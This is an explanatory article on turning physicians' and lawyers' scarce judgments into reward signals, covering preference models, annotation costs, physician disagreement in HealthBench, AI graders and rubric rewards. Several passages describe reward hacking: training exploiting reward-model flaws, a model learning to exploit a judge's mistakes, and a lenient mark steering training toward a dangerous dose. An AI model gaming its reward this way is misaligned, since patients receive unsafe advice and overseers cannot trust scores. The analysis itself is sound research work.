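# Getting scarce expert judgment into reward signals for medicine, law and security

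## How expert judgment becomes a reward, and why it runs short

Expert feedback is the use of judgments by physicians, lawyers, security analysts and other specialists to train a language model. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of writing until it predicts the next word well. At that point it can produce a bad medical answer as fluently as a good one. They then train it to raise a score, called a reward signal. For everyday requests, the score can be based on the opinions of almost any careful reader, but in specialist fields few people can judge the answers, their time is expensive, and they often disagree.

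Developers and researchers have therefore looked for ways to get more out of less expert time. They have asked experts for marking criteria or worked examples instead of comparisons, combined general models with specialist ones, let AI systems grade in an expert's place, and rewarded models for getting facts right when a program can check them. Structured expert judgment, an older practice from outside machine learning, weights each expert's judgments by their record on questions with known answers.

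### From one physician's choice to a trained model

In an invented example, a user writes that their mother takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The model produces two answers. Answer A is a warning that taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding, with a suggestion to ask her pharmacist about other painkillers. Answer B is that a few days of ibuprofen with food will do no harm. A physician reads both and picks A, and this choice is called a preference label.

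Developers collect many such labels and use them to fit a reward model, usually a language model whose final layer now gives a single number instead of the next word. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the standard assumption behind the fitting, the Bradley-Terry model. Each answer has a hidden quality score r, and the chance that a judge prefers A to B depends only on the gap between their scores:

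P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any gap into a probability, and a gap of zero gives even odds. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising this loss, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the reward model currently scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.5. The gap of 1.5 implies an 82% chance that the physician picks A. The physician did pick A, so the loss is small, about 0.20. If the physician had picked B, the loss would have been 1.70, and the correction to the gap would have been about four and a half times as large. Surprising labels change the model most, including those a tired physician gave by mistake.

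This formula causes two problems in specialist work. First, it uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to both changes no prediction. When both answers are dangerous, one still wins, and its score doesn't show that it is unacceptable. Second, the formula doesn't distinguish disagreement among experts from a small difference in quality. If three of four physicians choose A, the loss is lowest when A's score is about 1.1 higher, which corresponds to a 75% chance of choosing A. The reward model would learn the same gap if all four physicians found A slightly better but wavered, and three of them chose it.

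Developers can use the reward model in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because training would otherwise exploit any flaws in the reward model. Best-of-N selection leaves the language model unchanged. The model writes N answers to the same question, and the user sees the one with the highest score.

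Experts can also write demonstrations and rubrics. A demonstration is an answer or a piece of reasoning for the model to imitate. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, such as "mentions the bleeding risk", that a grader marks as met or not met. An AI annotator is a language model that supplies labels, grades or rubrics in place of a person. One that grades is usually called an AI judge.

Researchers commonly report agreement between judges with one of two statistics. Cohen's kappa corrects the raw rate of agreement for chance. If two physicians each mark 70% of answers acceptable, they would agree on 58% by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The intraclass correlation, used for numerical scores, estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences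 between the answers rather than from differences between judges and noise.

### What expert labels cost

Specialists can earn a lot for this work. CBS News reports in *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* that jobs filled by the recruiter Mercor pay an average of $105 an hour, with up to $350 for expertise in psychiatry and $50 for generalists. By October 2026, recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing a Bloomberg report.

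Those are top rates. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, compared pay advertised between 7 November and 4 December 2026. Median hourly pay ranged across platforms from $37 to $180 for medicine and nursing, and from $20 to $141 for law. Academic projects often pay less. Legal experts who validated the grading for *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultation, earned roughly $40 to $60 an hour. Two people with master's degrees in law earned $15 an hour for work on *LexPilot* (2026), a similar test for Chinese civil cases.

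People qualified for a particular question are scarce, and so are the hours they can spare, though the trade as a whole has plenty of people. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). OpenAI engaged 262 physicians for its medical benchmark HealthBench, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026). In January 2026 the company told Becker's that many of the same people had helped develop ChatGPT Health (*The health system-affiliated physicians advising OpenAI*). The overlap may mean that the pool of qualified physicians is small, or only that OpenAI kept the advisers it had already vetted.

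The hours experts spend are more informative than their hourly rates. Lawyers and legal scholars prepared or graded material for *LexRubric* (2026), *PLawBench* (2026) and *JudgmentBench* (2026), which test legal work. Clinicians wrote rubrics for medical documentation in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026). For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) had professionals compare finished work from 44 occupations.

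| Project | Experts | Output | Effort or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LexRubric* | three per task | reference answers and rubrics for 872 legal tasks | about $154,000 |
| *PLawBench* | 39 | legal questions with reference answers | about three hours per question |
| *JudgmentBench* | 51 | 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preference labels on 30 legal tasks | 242 hours |
| *Case-Specific Rubrics* | 20 | 3,108 clinical rubrics | 919 hours over five months |
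| Patwardhan and colleagues | professionals from the occupation concerned | comparisons of work on 220 tasks | over an hour per comparison |

The time an expert needs for one judgment depends mostly on how much they have to read. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* needed a little under five minutes for each score or preference. The graders in the OpenAI project needed more than twelve times as long, since a task could have up to 17 reference files. For each model, they made nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 in all. If each comparison took a separate hour, grading one model took about 2,000 hours of professional time, and the result was a grade for that model rather than a reward for training the next one.

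Calendar time is also a limit, because the 20 clinicians averaged about nine hours a month each. At $100 an hour, their rubrics cost $29.50 each, while OpenAI's model o3 produced one for about two cents. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* calls the cost of expert-written rubrics prohibitive and gives it as the direct reason for automating them.

Experts often disagree, even when their labels are expensive. In the OpenAI project, experts agreed with one another on 71% of comparisons. An automated grader agreed with them on 66%, only five points lower. How to interpret these figures depends on why the experts disagreed.

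### Three reasons why experts disagree

Several physicians judging the warfarin answers may disagree about a fact, such as whether a few days of ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in someone on warfarin. It does, and clinical evidence can settle the disagreement. A factual question like this has an answer even if nobody on the panel knows it.

Experts may also disagree because they lack information. The user did not mention the mother's age, her kidney function or any history of ulcers. One physician pictures a healthy woman of 55, another a frail one of 85, and each gives a sound judgment about a different patient. Gaps in the instructions have the same effect. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Asking the same people again will not expose the problem,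 because each can apply their own definition consistently. For *LexPilot*, two legal experts went through 800 draft consultations just to separate the complete ones from those with something missing. This took each of them 15 hours, or about a minute per consultation.

The physicians may also agree on every fact and every detail of the case and still want different answers. One wants the model to urge the user to call a doctor that day, because a missed bleed can kill. Another thinks constant warnings send healthy people to clinics and teach users to ignore advice. They differ in values or tolerance for risk, so more evidence about warfarin will not settle the disagreement.

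Depending on the disagreement, resolving it means looking up a fact, filling in missing details of the case, or deciding whose tolerance for risk should govern. In all three situations, the reward model receives only split labels. Some splits are also noise, because people give ratings even when they have no settled view. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Their data concern harmfulness in general conversations, so the figure does not transfer directly to physicians, but it is a reason not to treat every split as a disagreement between considered opinions.

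### When one expert may count for more than another

Whether it is legitimate to give better experts more influence depends on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

In the extension role, annotators judge cases for designers who have no time to judge every case themselves. Coyne's example is InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they selected annotators using a soft cut-off of 75% agreement with themselves. When annotators have this role, a designer may overrule any label, and the best annotator is the one who most closely reproduces the designer's view.

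When annotators serve as evidence, they know something that the designers do not. Coyne's example is whether a model has given the correct dose of a medicine. The designers have no better access to the answer, so it would be irrational for them to ignore the annotators. It makes sense here to select annotators by expertise and to measure their agreement with statistics such as Cohen's kappa, because they are all trying to identify the same fact.

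Weighting experts' votes by their accuracy also makes sense. Three physicians who are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, give a correct majority verdict about 90% of the time. If one is instead right 95% of the time and the other two 60% of the time, the majority is right only 82% of the time, which is worse than the best physician alone.

Coyne treats evidence about what a community believes or prefers as a separate case. Questions about offensiveness need a representative pool of raters, and the spread of their answers is the finding, so a low kappa does not indicate failure.

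When annotators have authority, their judgment counts because they are a representative group with a mandate to decide, somewhat like a small legislature. Their judgments need not track a correct answer, and giving one member more votes for a good record on factual questions would undermine the group's authority. Coyne adds that annotators have this authority only if they are selected to be representative and, probably, have the designers' consent. Few panels of specialists would qualify. A group of cardiologists, for example, does not represent the patients who bear the risk of bleeding, even if it represents cardiologists.

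So a physician's good record on drug interactions is a reason to give their judgment more weight on whether ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin, but not on how much risk the mother should accept. When panel members imagined different patients, weighting their answers only selects one imagined patient over another.

The usual weighting formula has this limit. Liu and colleagues describe a version of the Bradley-Terry model that gives each annotator a reliability parameter β, so that the probability of preferring A becomes σ(β(r_A − r_B)). With the earlier gap of 1.5, an annotator with β = 2 picks A 95% of the time and one with β = 0.2 only 57%. The model assumes that both are judging the same quality, r, and that the second judges it less well. That is reasonable when the question is about a dose, but when annotators differ in their values, the model treats a dissenter as unreliable.

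Projects can slip from one role into another without anyone noticing. *PLawBench* chose 17 of its 39 legal experts to lead validation because they best matched the researchers' requirements and logical frameworks. That is a sensible way to get consistent material, and it fits extension. It is weaker support for the claim that the answers are legally correct, since people selected for thinking alike may share mistakes. Coyne allows the two roles to coincide when the designers want only the truth, but then they should select people for getting it right.

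Coyne proposes splitting the work among separate sets of annotators, with separate instructions for accuracy, tone, offensiveness and so on. This makes the process more complicated and, as Coyne concedes, doesn't settle how to weight the parts. In medicine, it would save physicians' time, because deciding whether an answer should sound cheerful doesn't require a physician.

### Oversight quality

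All these methods should be compared on oversight quality, which is how reliably a reward separates acceptable from unacceptable specialist work. Catching serious errors matters most, and the reward should remain reliable after developers have trained a model against it. The usual measure, accuracy on preference labels that the reward model has not seen, is a poor guide to oversight quality. For example, if the right choice in 20 of 1,000 test pairs depends on recognizing a dangerous error, a reward model that gets all 20 wrong and 90% of the rest right scores 88%. A hospital should prefer one that gets all 20 right and 86% of the rest, even though it scores only 86%.

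Training against the reward makes matters worse because, as Liu and colleagues explain, optimisation steers a model towards answers that the reward model overrates, including kinds of answer that were rare or absent in the labelled data. Best-of-N selection has the same weakness. Suppose one answer in fifty contains a dangerous error, and the reward model scores such answers above all others. A user who receives a single answer sees the error 2% of the time, but a user who receives the highest-scoring of 64 answers sees it 73% of the time, because that is the chance that at least one of the 64 contains it. Experts have to read the trained model's own answers to find such failures, so a developer who saves physicians' time on labelling has to reserve some of it for checking.

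## Physicians grading AI answers: how often they disagree, and about what

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 to test medical AI. To check its automated grader, the company had two or more physicians grade the same AI answers and published the grades. With this data, researchers can measure how often physicians agree before treating their grades as the standard for a cheaper substitute for physicians.

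### How HealthBench works

HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations, each ending with a user's message that the model has to answer. Physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for judging the answers, or nearly ten per conversation. The 262 physicians came from 60 countries, according to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a public reimplementation. OpenAI generated some of the conversations synthetically and got others from people trying to make models fail, as Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports, so they are not records of real consultations.

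Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, used the criteria to grade Google's AI-written search summaries, and they quote two. An answer gains 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin after a missed one. The answer's score is:

score = points for all criteria met / total positive points available

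Suppose the rubric for the ibuprofen question has four criteria: warns of serious bleeding (+10), suggests asking a pharmacist (+6), uses plain language (+4), and says a few days of ibuprofen is safe (−10). Answer A meets the first three and scores 20/20, or 1. Answer B uses plain language but says a few days is safe, so it scores −6/20, or −0.3. Answer C meets the first three criteria but also says a few days is safe, so it scores 10/20, or 0.5. An answer that only warns about bleeding gets the same score, so the total doesn't show which of the two contains dangerous advice.

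Implementations also differ in how they handle negative scores. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) averages the scores over all conversations, then raises a negative average to zero. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) raises each answer's negative score to zero before averaging, which makes Answer B no worse than a blank reply.

Some of the criteria are wrong or contradict each other. Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 of the conversations for Japan and had physicians review every criterion. More than a third of the problems they corrected came from the original HealthBench. One criterion deducted 8 points for desirable first-aid instructions. Another rubric awarded 7 points for stopping a medication and also deducted 10 for it. Hisada and colleagues attribute such contradictions to several physicians writing criteria without reconciling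 them, so the rubrics themselves contain some expert disagreement.

Physicians also score badly on criteria written by physicians. Inspect Evals lists a score of 0.13 for physicians who wrote answers without AI help. In *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese benchmark with 30 criteria per case, physicians answered 285 cases and a separate group of physicians marked the answers, which met about 10 of the 30 criteria on average. What experts ask for when marking clearly differs from what they write themselves, though this may be because busy physicians write less.

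### Testing the AI grader

Physicians can't grade every answer from every new model, so OpenAI uses its model GPT-4.1 to grade them. OpenAI tested GPT-4.1 by comparing its grades with physicians' grades on 34 general criteria, such as whether an answer refers an emergency appropriately.

The comparison uses a statistic called macro F1, which is the plain average of two F1 scores, one for "met" marks and one for "not met" marks. The F1 score for "met" combines the share of the grader's "met" marks that the physicians agreed with and the share of the physicians' "met" marks that the grader also gave. Averaging the two scores exposes a grader that always answers "met". It would be right 77% of the time, because physicians marked that share of criteria as met, but its macro F1 would be only 0.44.

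GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, agreeing with the physicians about as closely as they agreed with one another. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the test on a random sample of 3,000 cases and got 0.707 for GPT-4.1, against 0.681 between physicians. *MeditronFO* (2026), which describes a method for building clinical models, reports 0.698 for Google's Gemma-4-31B, against 0.672 for the physicians.

These results cover only the 34 general criteria. In the work by Agnoli and colleagues, 85% of the criteria that GPT-4.1 applied were each specific to one conversation, and the test has no physicians' marks for such criteria. Agreement on the general criteria is a weak guide to agreement on the rest. Gemma and GPT-4.1 did almost equally well on the test, yet Gemma scored one OpenAI model 6.9 points higher than OpenAI had reported using GPT-4.1. On the hardest 1,000 conversations, the difference was 11.6 points.

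AI graders can also match physicians on one kind of case and fall short on another. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), agreement between physicians was 77% on one set of cases and 88% on another. The best AI judge did slightly better on both, but no single unmodified model matched the physicians on all five sets. GPT-5 gave the highest scores of three judges on one set, but scored answers 15 points lower than the physicians did on another.

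### Where the disagreement comes from

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians from OpenAI's HealthBench test. The judgments covered 29,511 cases, where a case is one answer checked against one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

Pairs of physicians disagreed 22% of the time and agreed 78% of the time. Because most marks were "met", they would have agreed about 65% of the time by chance, so Cohen's kappa was roughly 0.38. Physicians seem to agree more when they judge only whether an answer is correct. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), they agreed on 84% of answers, with a kappa of 0.61.

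Borgohain and Mariathas then divided up the variance, which measures how much the marks differ across the whole dataset. In their model, part of the variance comes from each physician's general tendency to mark "met", part comes from each criterion's general tendency to be met, and the rest is unexplained.

| Source | Share of variance in the marks |
|---|---|
| Which physician was marking | 2.4% |
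| Which criterion the physician was applying | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 81.8% |

The physician's share of 2.4% measures leniency, or how readily a physician marks criteria as met. A typical physician's rate of "met" marks is six or seven percentage points above or below the average. Dropping the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. Because leniency is different from accuracy, we can't conclude from the 2.4% whether some physicians deserve more weight than others. Two physicians could each mark 77% of criteria as met and still disagree on up to 46% of cases.

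The criterion's share is larger because AI answers meet some criteria much more often than others. Knowing the criterion helps predict whether an answer will pass, but the criterion explains only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagree.

Borgohain and Mariathas overstate the disagreement when they interpret the remaining 81.8% as noise in the physicians' judgments, meaning individual reactions to particular cases and inconsistency from one moment to the next. Their model has no term for the case itself, so the remainder also includes differences between answers that both physicians noticed. For example, if one answer clearly mentions the bleeding risk and another clearly omits it, the two answers get different marks even though the physicians agree. A rough calculation from the 22% rate suggests that about 60 of the 82 points are disagreement and the other 22 are differences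 that physicians agree on.

They also tried a model in which each physician could be strict on some criteria and lenient on others. These differences accounted for about 8% of the variance, which was half of the share previously attributed to the criterion and more than three times the share for general leniency. Physicians therefore seem to have somewhat different standards for particular criteria, as people with different tolerance for risk would.

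### Missing information and borderline answers

In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Some left out information that the user could have supplied, or had ambiguous wording. Others raised questions that medicine has not settled. Borgohain and Mariathas compared how often physicians disagreed in each group:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed | Odds ratio |
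|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 (baseline) |
| Medical ambiguity only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The 28.0% disagreement rate when information is missing gives odds of 0.39, and the comparison rate of 13.2% gives 0.15, so missing information multiplies the odds of disagreement by about 2.55. Genuine medical ambiguity made no detectable difference.

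The result fits the ibuprofen example, in which physicians with too little information pictured different patients. It suggests that organisers could reduce disagreement by writing fuller cases, without hiring more experts. The gain would probably be modest, because the uncertainty labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The result also comes from comparing different conversations, since nobody added the missing details and asked the physicians again. Some of the gap may come from the criteria used in those conversations, because criteria about asking the user for more context had the highest rate of disagreement of any group, at 30%.

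In the result for medical ambiguity, the physicians were marking whether an answer met a criterion, not choosing a treatment. Two physicians who would treat a patient differently can still agree that an answer states that the evidence is uncertain.

Physicians also disagreed more often on borderline answers. They disagreed on 1.9% of cases where the answers were nearly always marked "met", and on 38.5% of cases where the answers were marked "met" less than half the time. Part of this pattern is automatic, because Borgohain and Mariathas used the same marks to measure an answer's quality and to detect disagreement. When they left out the marks on the case in question, quality explained about 3% of the variation.

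It is hard to predict from the text which cases will divide physicians, so a developer with little expert time can't easily pick out those cases to send to a larger panel. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict disagreement from features such as the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion. Given one disputed and one undisputed case, their best model ranked the disputed one higher 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models that used a numerical representation of the full text did no better than guessing.

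The data have gaps that more analysis can't fill. Most cases (94.1%) have marks from exactly two physicians, so most disputes are ties, with no majority to show which mark was unusual. Physicians did not disagree less when marking within their own specialty, but Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had marked, so they could have missed a real effect. No physician marked the same case twice, so the data can't show how consistent each physician is. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies with atypical cells and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. If physicians marking AI answers are anywhere near as inconsistent, many disputes in HealthBench are between marks that the physicians might change if they marked the case again.

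### What it means to match physicians

Disagreement among physicians caps the score an AI grader can reach. Borgohain and Mariathas argue that GPT-4.1's 0.709 reflects this cap, but the cap is higher. Suppose two physicians mark every case and disagree on 22% of them. On those cases, any grader matches exactly one of the two. If it gave the agreed mark on all the others, it would match 89% of the physicians' marks, with a macro F1 of up to about 0.86.

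If a grader matches physicians 78% of the time, as often as they match each other, it contradicts a given physician in 22% of cases on average. When two physicians disagree on a yes-or-no judgment, the grader must contradict one of them, which accounts for 11 of those 22 points. The other 11 come from cases where the physicians agreed, so in 1,000 cases the grader would contradict both about 110 times. A third physician with the same rate of agreement would do so equally often, so the grader is no worse than a colleague by this measure. But the rate doesn't show whether those 110 cases are missed emergencies or minor disagreements about tone.

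One remedy is to settle the disputes before using the labels. For the Japanese version, two physicians independently marked the same answers and agreed on 75.6% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.51. Physicians and researchers then reviewed the disagreements and decided the final labels. The best AI grader scored 0.851 against those labels. This isn't directly comparable to the 75.6%, which measures how often the physicians agreed with each other. Two physicians who each matched the final label 86% of the time, with independent errors, would agree with each other only 76% of the time, so the AI grader was probably about as good as one of the physicians.

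Some disagreements between physicians should be left unresolved because more than one answer is defensible. *AcuityBench* (2026), which tests whether models can judge how urgently a patient needs care, uses physicians' agreement to separate clear cases from ambiguous ones. It scores models on accuracy in the clear cases and on how well they reflect the physicians' uncertainty in the ambiguous ones. A substitute for expert labels could be scored the same way, so contradicting physicians who all agreed would count as an error.

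### Preferred answers and safe answers

HealthBench's physicians marked criteria one at a time. On MOOVE, a clinician-run platform, clinicians see two answers without knowing which models wrote them, pick the better one, and rate each from −2 to +2 on qualities such as harmlessness and accuracy. A negative rating means the answer is misleading or unsafe.

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues analyzed 18,685 choices that 736 clinicians made between answers from 13 models. They concluded that preference and safety diverge, and that a ranking by preference should not serve as a ranking by safety. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) extended the analysis to 26,804 choices. The model that clinicians liked most had a harmlessness failure rate of 18.0%, compared with 7.2% for the runner-up.

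The comparison between models is weak evidence because the models did not all answer the same questions. For example, models that can read images got more of the difficult image cases. The paper reports a correlation of −0.61 between preference and failure, but the figures it lists for 12 models give a correlation of about −0.06, which is almost none.

The better evidence comes from 5,168 comparisons in which the same clinician chose between two answers and rated both. The chosen answer had a lower harmlessness rating than the rejected one in only 4.0% of comparisons. Its rating was equal or lower in 46.0%, and Elhassan and colleagues count these choices as carrying no positive safety signal. But nearly all of them were ties, and a clinician who finds two answers equally safe has to choose on some other ground. When the harmlessness ratings differed, the clinician chose the answer rated safer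 about 93% of the time. That figure may overstate how closely preferences track safety, since a clinician who already likes an answer may rate it as safer.

Elhassan and colleagues also found that length, clarity and completeness predicted the choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. They call the first group surface features, but an incomplete answer can be dangerous, such as one about warfarin that omits the bleeding risk. The two groups overlap so much that we can't tell from the data which one clinicians were responding to.

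Preferences fail more seriously when both answers are bad. On questions that required reading an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, 89.9% of the answers failed on accuracy or harmlessness. If clinicians compared those answers in pairs, both answers failed in at least four pairs out of five, yet one was still preferred. Elhassan and colleagues propose reversing a preference when the clinician rated the rejected answer as safer or more accurate. This corrects the rare contradictions between preferences and ratings, but when both electrocardiogram answers fail, it would only change which one wins. An AI annotator that reproduced all of those preferences would have learned to rank wrong or unsafe answers against each other, and the developer would need the clinicians' separate safety ratings to find out.

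## Physicians' marking criteria as rewards

A rubric can give two unsafe answers low scores, whereas a preference label only marks one as better than the other. A rubric also makes better use of a physician's time, because an AI judge can apply the physician's criteria to every answer the model writes during training, and there can be tens of thousands.

### From criteria to a reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics to train models on medical and scientific questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the criteria for about 20,000 medical questions, using a reference answer to each as a stand-in for expert guidance. It labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a common mistake to avoid). The researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively.

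During training, the model writes 16 answers to each question, and an AI judge marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0). The reward is a weighted sum, divided by the total weight so that long and short rubrics are comparable:

reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j and cⱼ is its mark. An answer earns a pitfall criterion's weight by avoiding the mistake it describes. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compares each answer's reward with the average for all 16. It makes above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely.

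One question in the dataset is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends starting with only about 150 because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. A cautious hypothetical answer might recommend about 150 mEq and explain why giving the full amount at once would be risky. A reckless one might note that the case is severe and needs care, work through the formula with the patient's figures, and recommend all 780 mEq.

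| Criterion | Weight | Cautious answer | Reckless answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then the safer dose | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Notes a severe case that needs caution | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood results | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
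| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| **Reward** | 5.3 in all | 2.6/5.3 = 0.49 | 2.0/5.3 = 0.38 |

The cautious answer scores only slightly higher than the reckless one. The fourth criterion has two parts, and the reckless answer satisfies only the first. If a lenient judge marks the criterion as met anyway, the reckless answer scores 2.7/5.3, or 0.51. That one mark puts it ahead of the cautious answer, so training favours the dangerous dose.

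Gunjal and colleagues also gave the judge all the criteria together and had it rate the answer from 1 to 10. Nobody has to choose numerical weights, and the judge can treat a dangerous dose as outweighing everything else, but the rating doesn't show which criteria the answer failed. This version did better overall than the weighted sum, and it produced all the rubric results in the next table.

### Where expert input made a difference

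In the most useful comparison, Gunjal and colleagues trained copies of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in different ways on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested them on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| AI judge's rating, with nothing to mark against | 23.9% |
| AI judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0% |
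| AI-written rubrics based on reference answers | 35.9% |
| Physician-written rubrics | 34.8% |

The largest gains came from giving the judge something specific to mark against. Compared with the bare rating, a reference answer added 7.8 points, AI-written criteria without a reference added 8.1, and criteria based on a reference answer added 12.0. Expert knowledge therefore helped, but instead of writing the criteria themselves, physicians could supply a good answer and have a model break it into criteria.

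Small differences in the table don't support a ranking. AI-written rubrics based on references scored 35.9% in one comparison and 37.2% in another, apparently with the same set-up. The 1.1-point gap between physicians' rubrics and the best AI-written ones could easily be chance. So could the 0.3 points by which rubrics without references beat the rating against a reference, although Gunjal and colleagues call that difference significant.

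The benefit of a reference answer also depends on which model writes the criteria. Without references, rubrics from OpenAI's o3-mini led to a score of 32.4% and rubrics from GPT-4o to 34.2%, almost the same as the physicians' rubrics. A more capable model may already contain much of the information the reference would supply.

The test favours rubric training because HealthBench scores answers with physicians' rubrics. GPT-4o-mini was also the judge in both training and testing, so a model that learned to exploit its mistakes in training would have gained from them in the test too. Imitating experts was at a particular disadvantage, since physicians' own answers also score badly on HealthBench. The 20.4% result shows that imitation is a poor way to satisfy HealthBench's criteria, but it doesn't show that imitation produces worse medical advice.

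In a separate test, Gunjal and colleagues checked whether the judges could tell good answers from bad. They had a model make clinician-vetted answers worse, for example by removing a warning or adding outdated information, and had judges of different sizes rate both versions. Rubrics made every judge more accurate, and small judges improved most. But they kept only degraded answers that were free of dangerous advice, so the test can't show whether rubrics help a judge catch the most serious errors.

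### Physicians editing AI drafts

*ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave physicians a larger role. It used 7,034 medical questions from public collections of conversations with AI models, each with two competing answers. Three physicians independently chose the better answer in each pair. They were unanimous on 55.2% of pairs and split two to one on the rest (kappa 0.47).

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 drafted a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria from the question, both answers and the majority's choice. One physician corrected the draft and another reviewed the corrected version. If they disagreed, the rubric went back for another round. The two physicians accepted 75.3% of rubrics in the first round and all of them by the third.

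The work took 111 physicians a total of 632 hours and cost $15,173, or $2.16 per question. If those hours cover the labels as well as the editing, physicians spent about 5.4 minutes on each question, or roughly a minute on each of three labels and at least two reviews. A physician can spot an obvious mistake in a minute, but has little time to notice what is missing from a list of 20 criteria.

Lyu and colleagues then looked for recurring patterns in the rubrics. They sorted the rubrics by urgency, uncertainty, type of task, and whether the user was a professional. They grouped similar criteria within each category and worked with physicians to condense them into 119 general principles. One principle, for potentially serious cases, is to use calm language and give clear next steps, including when to seek emergency care. For a new question, GPT-5.1 finds the relevant principles and turns them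 into specific criteria, so no physician needs to see the question. The researchers added 16,872 questions to the training set this way.

They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on each kind of rubric. The last column of the table comes from another medical test, LLMEval-Med.

| Criteria used in training | HealthBench | HealthBench, hardest 1,000 | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 40.6 | 5.2 | 66.1 |
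| AI drafts | 46.9 | 21.2 | 85.3 |
| Physician-edited drafts | 51.0 | 22.9 | 81.7 |
| From principles, same questions | 51.1 | 24.4 | 80.7 |
| From principles, with the added questions | 52.9 | 27.2 | 87.2 |

On the hardest questions, the AI drafts account for 16.0 of the 17.7 points gained with physician-edited rubrics. However, the drafts already contained expert input, because GPT-5.1 was told which answer most physicians preferred. Editing helped more on HealthBench as a whole, where it added 4.1 points. Lyu and colleagues credit the edits with making safety-critical behaviour more consistent, but the model trained on unedited drafts scored 3.6 points higher on safety and ethics. Principles did about as well as individually edited rubrics and required no further physician time per question, so they make the most efficient use of experts here.

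### What happens to the physician who disagrees

Majority voting discarded one physician's choice on 44.8% of the pairs, or about 3,150 questions. GPT-5.1 was given the winner of each vote but not the margin, so it drafted criteria the same way for two-to-one splits and unanimous votes.

The harm depends on why the physicians disagreed. If two of the three were wrong about a fact, the vote turns their mistake into a criterion, although other physicians may catch it during editing. If they imagined different patients, a rubric can do better than a vote, because an editor can add a criterion that all three could support. In the ibuprofen example, that could be "asks about age, kidney function and past ulcers". If they differed in their tolerance for risk, the majority's tolerance becomes the standard.

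Condensing rubrics into principles can suppress a minority view further. If a quarter of physicians hold a view, they will be the majority on about 16% of random three-person panels, so their view would still appear in some individual rubrics. But it could disappear from principles that summarise common patterns and need physicians' agreement. The principle about calm language, for instance, reflects one view of how much to alarm a patient.

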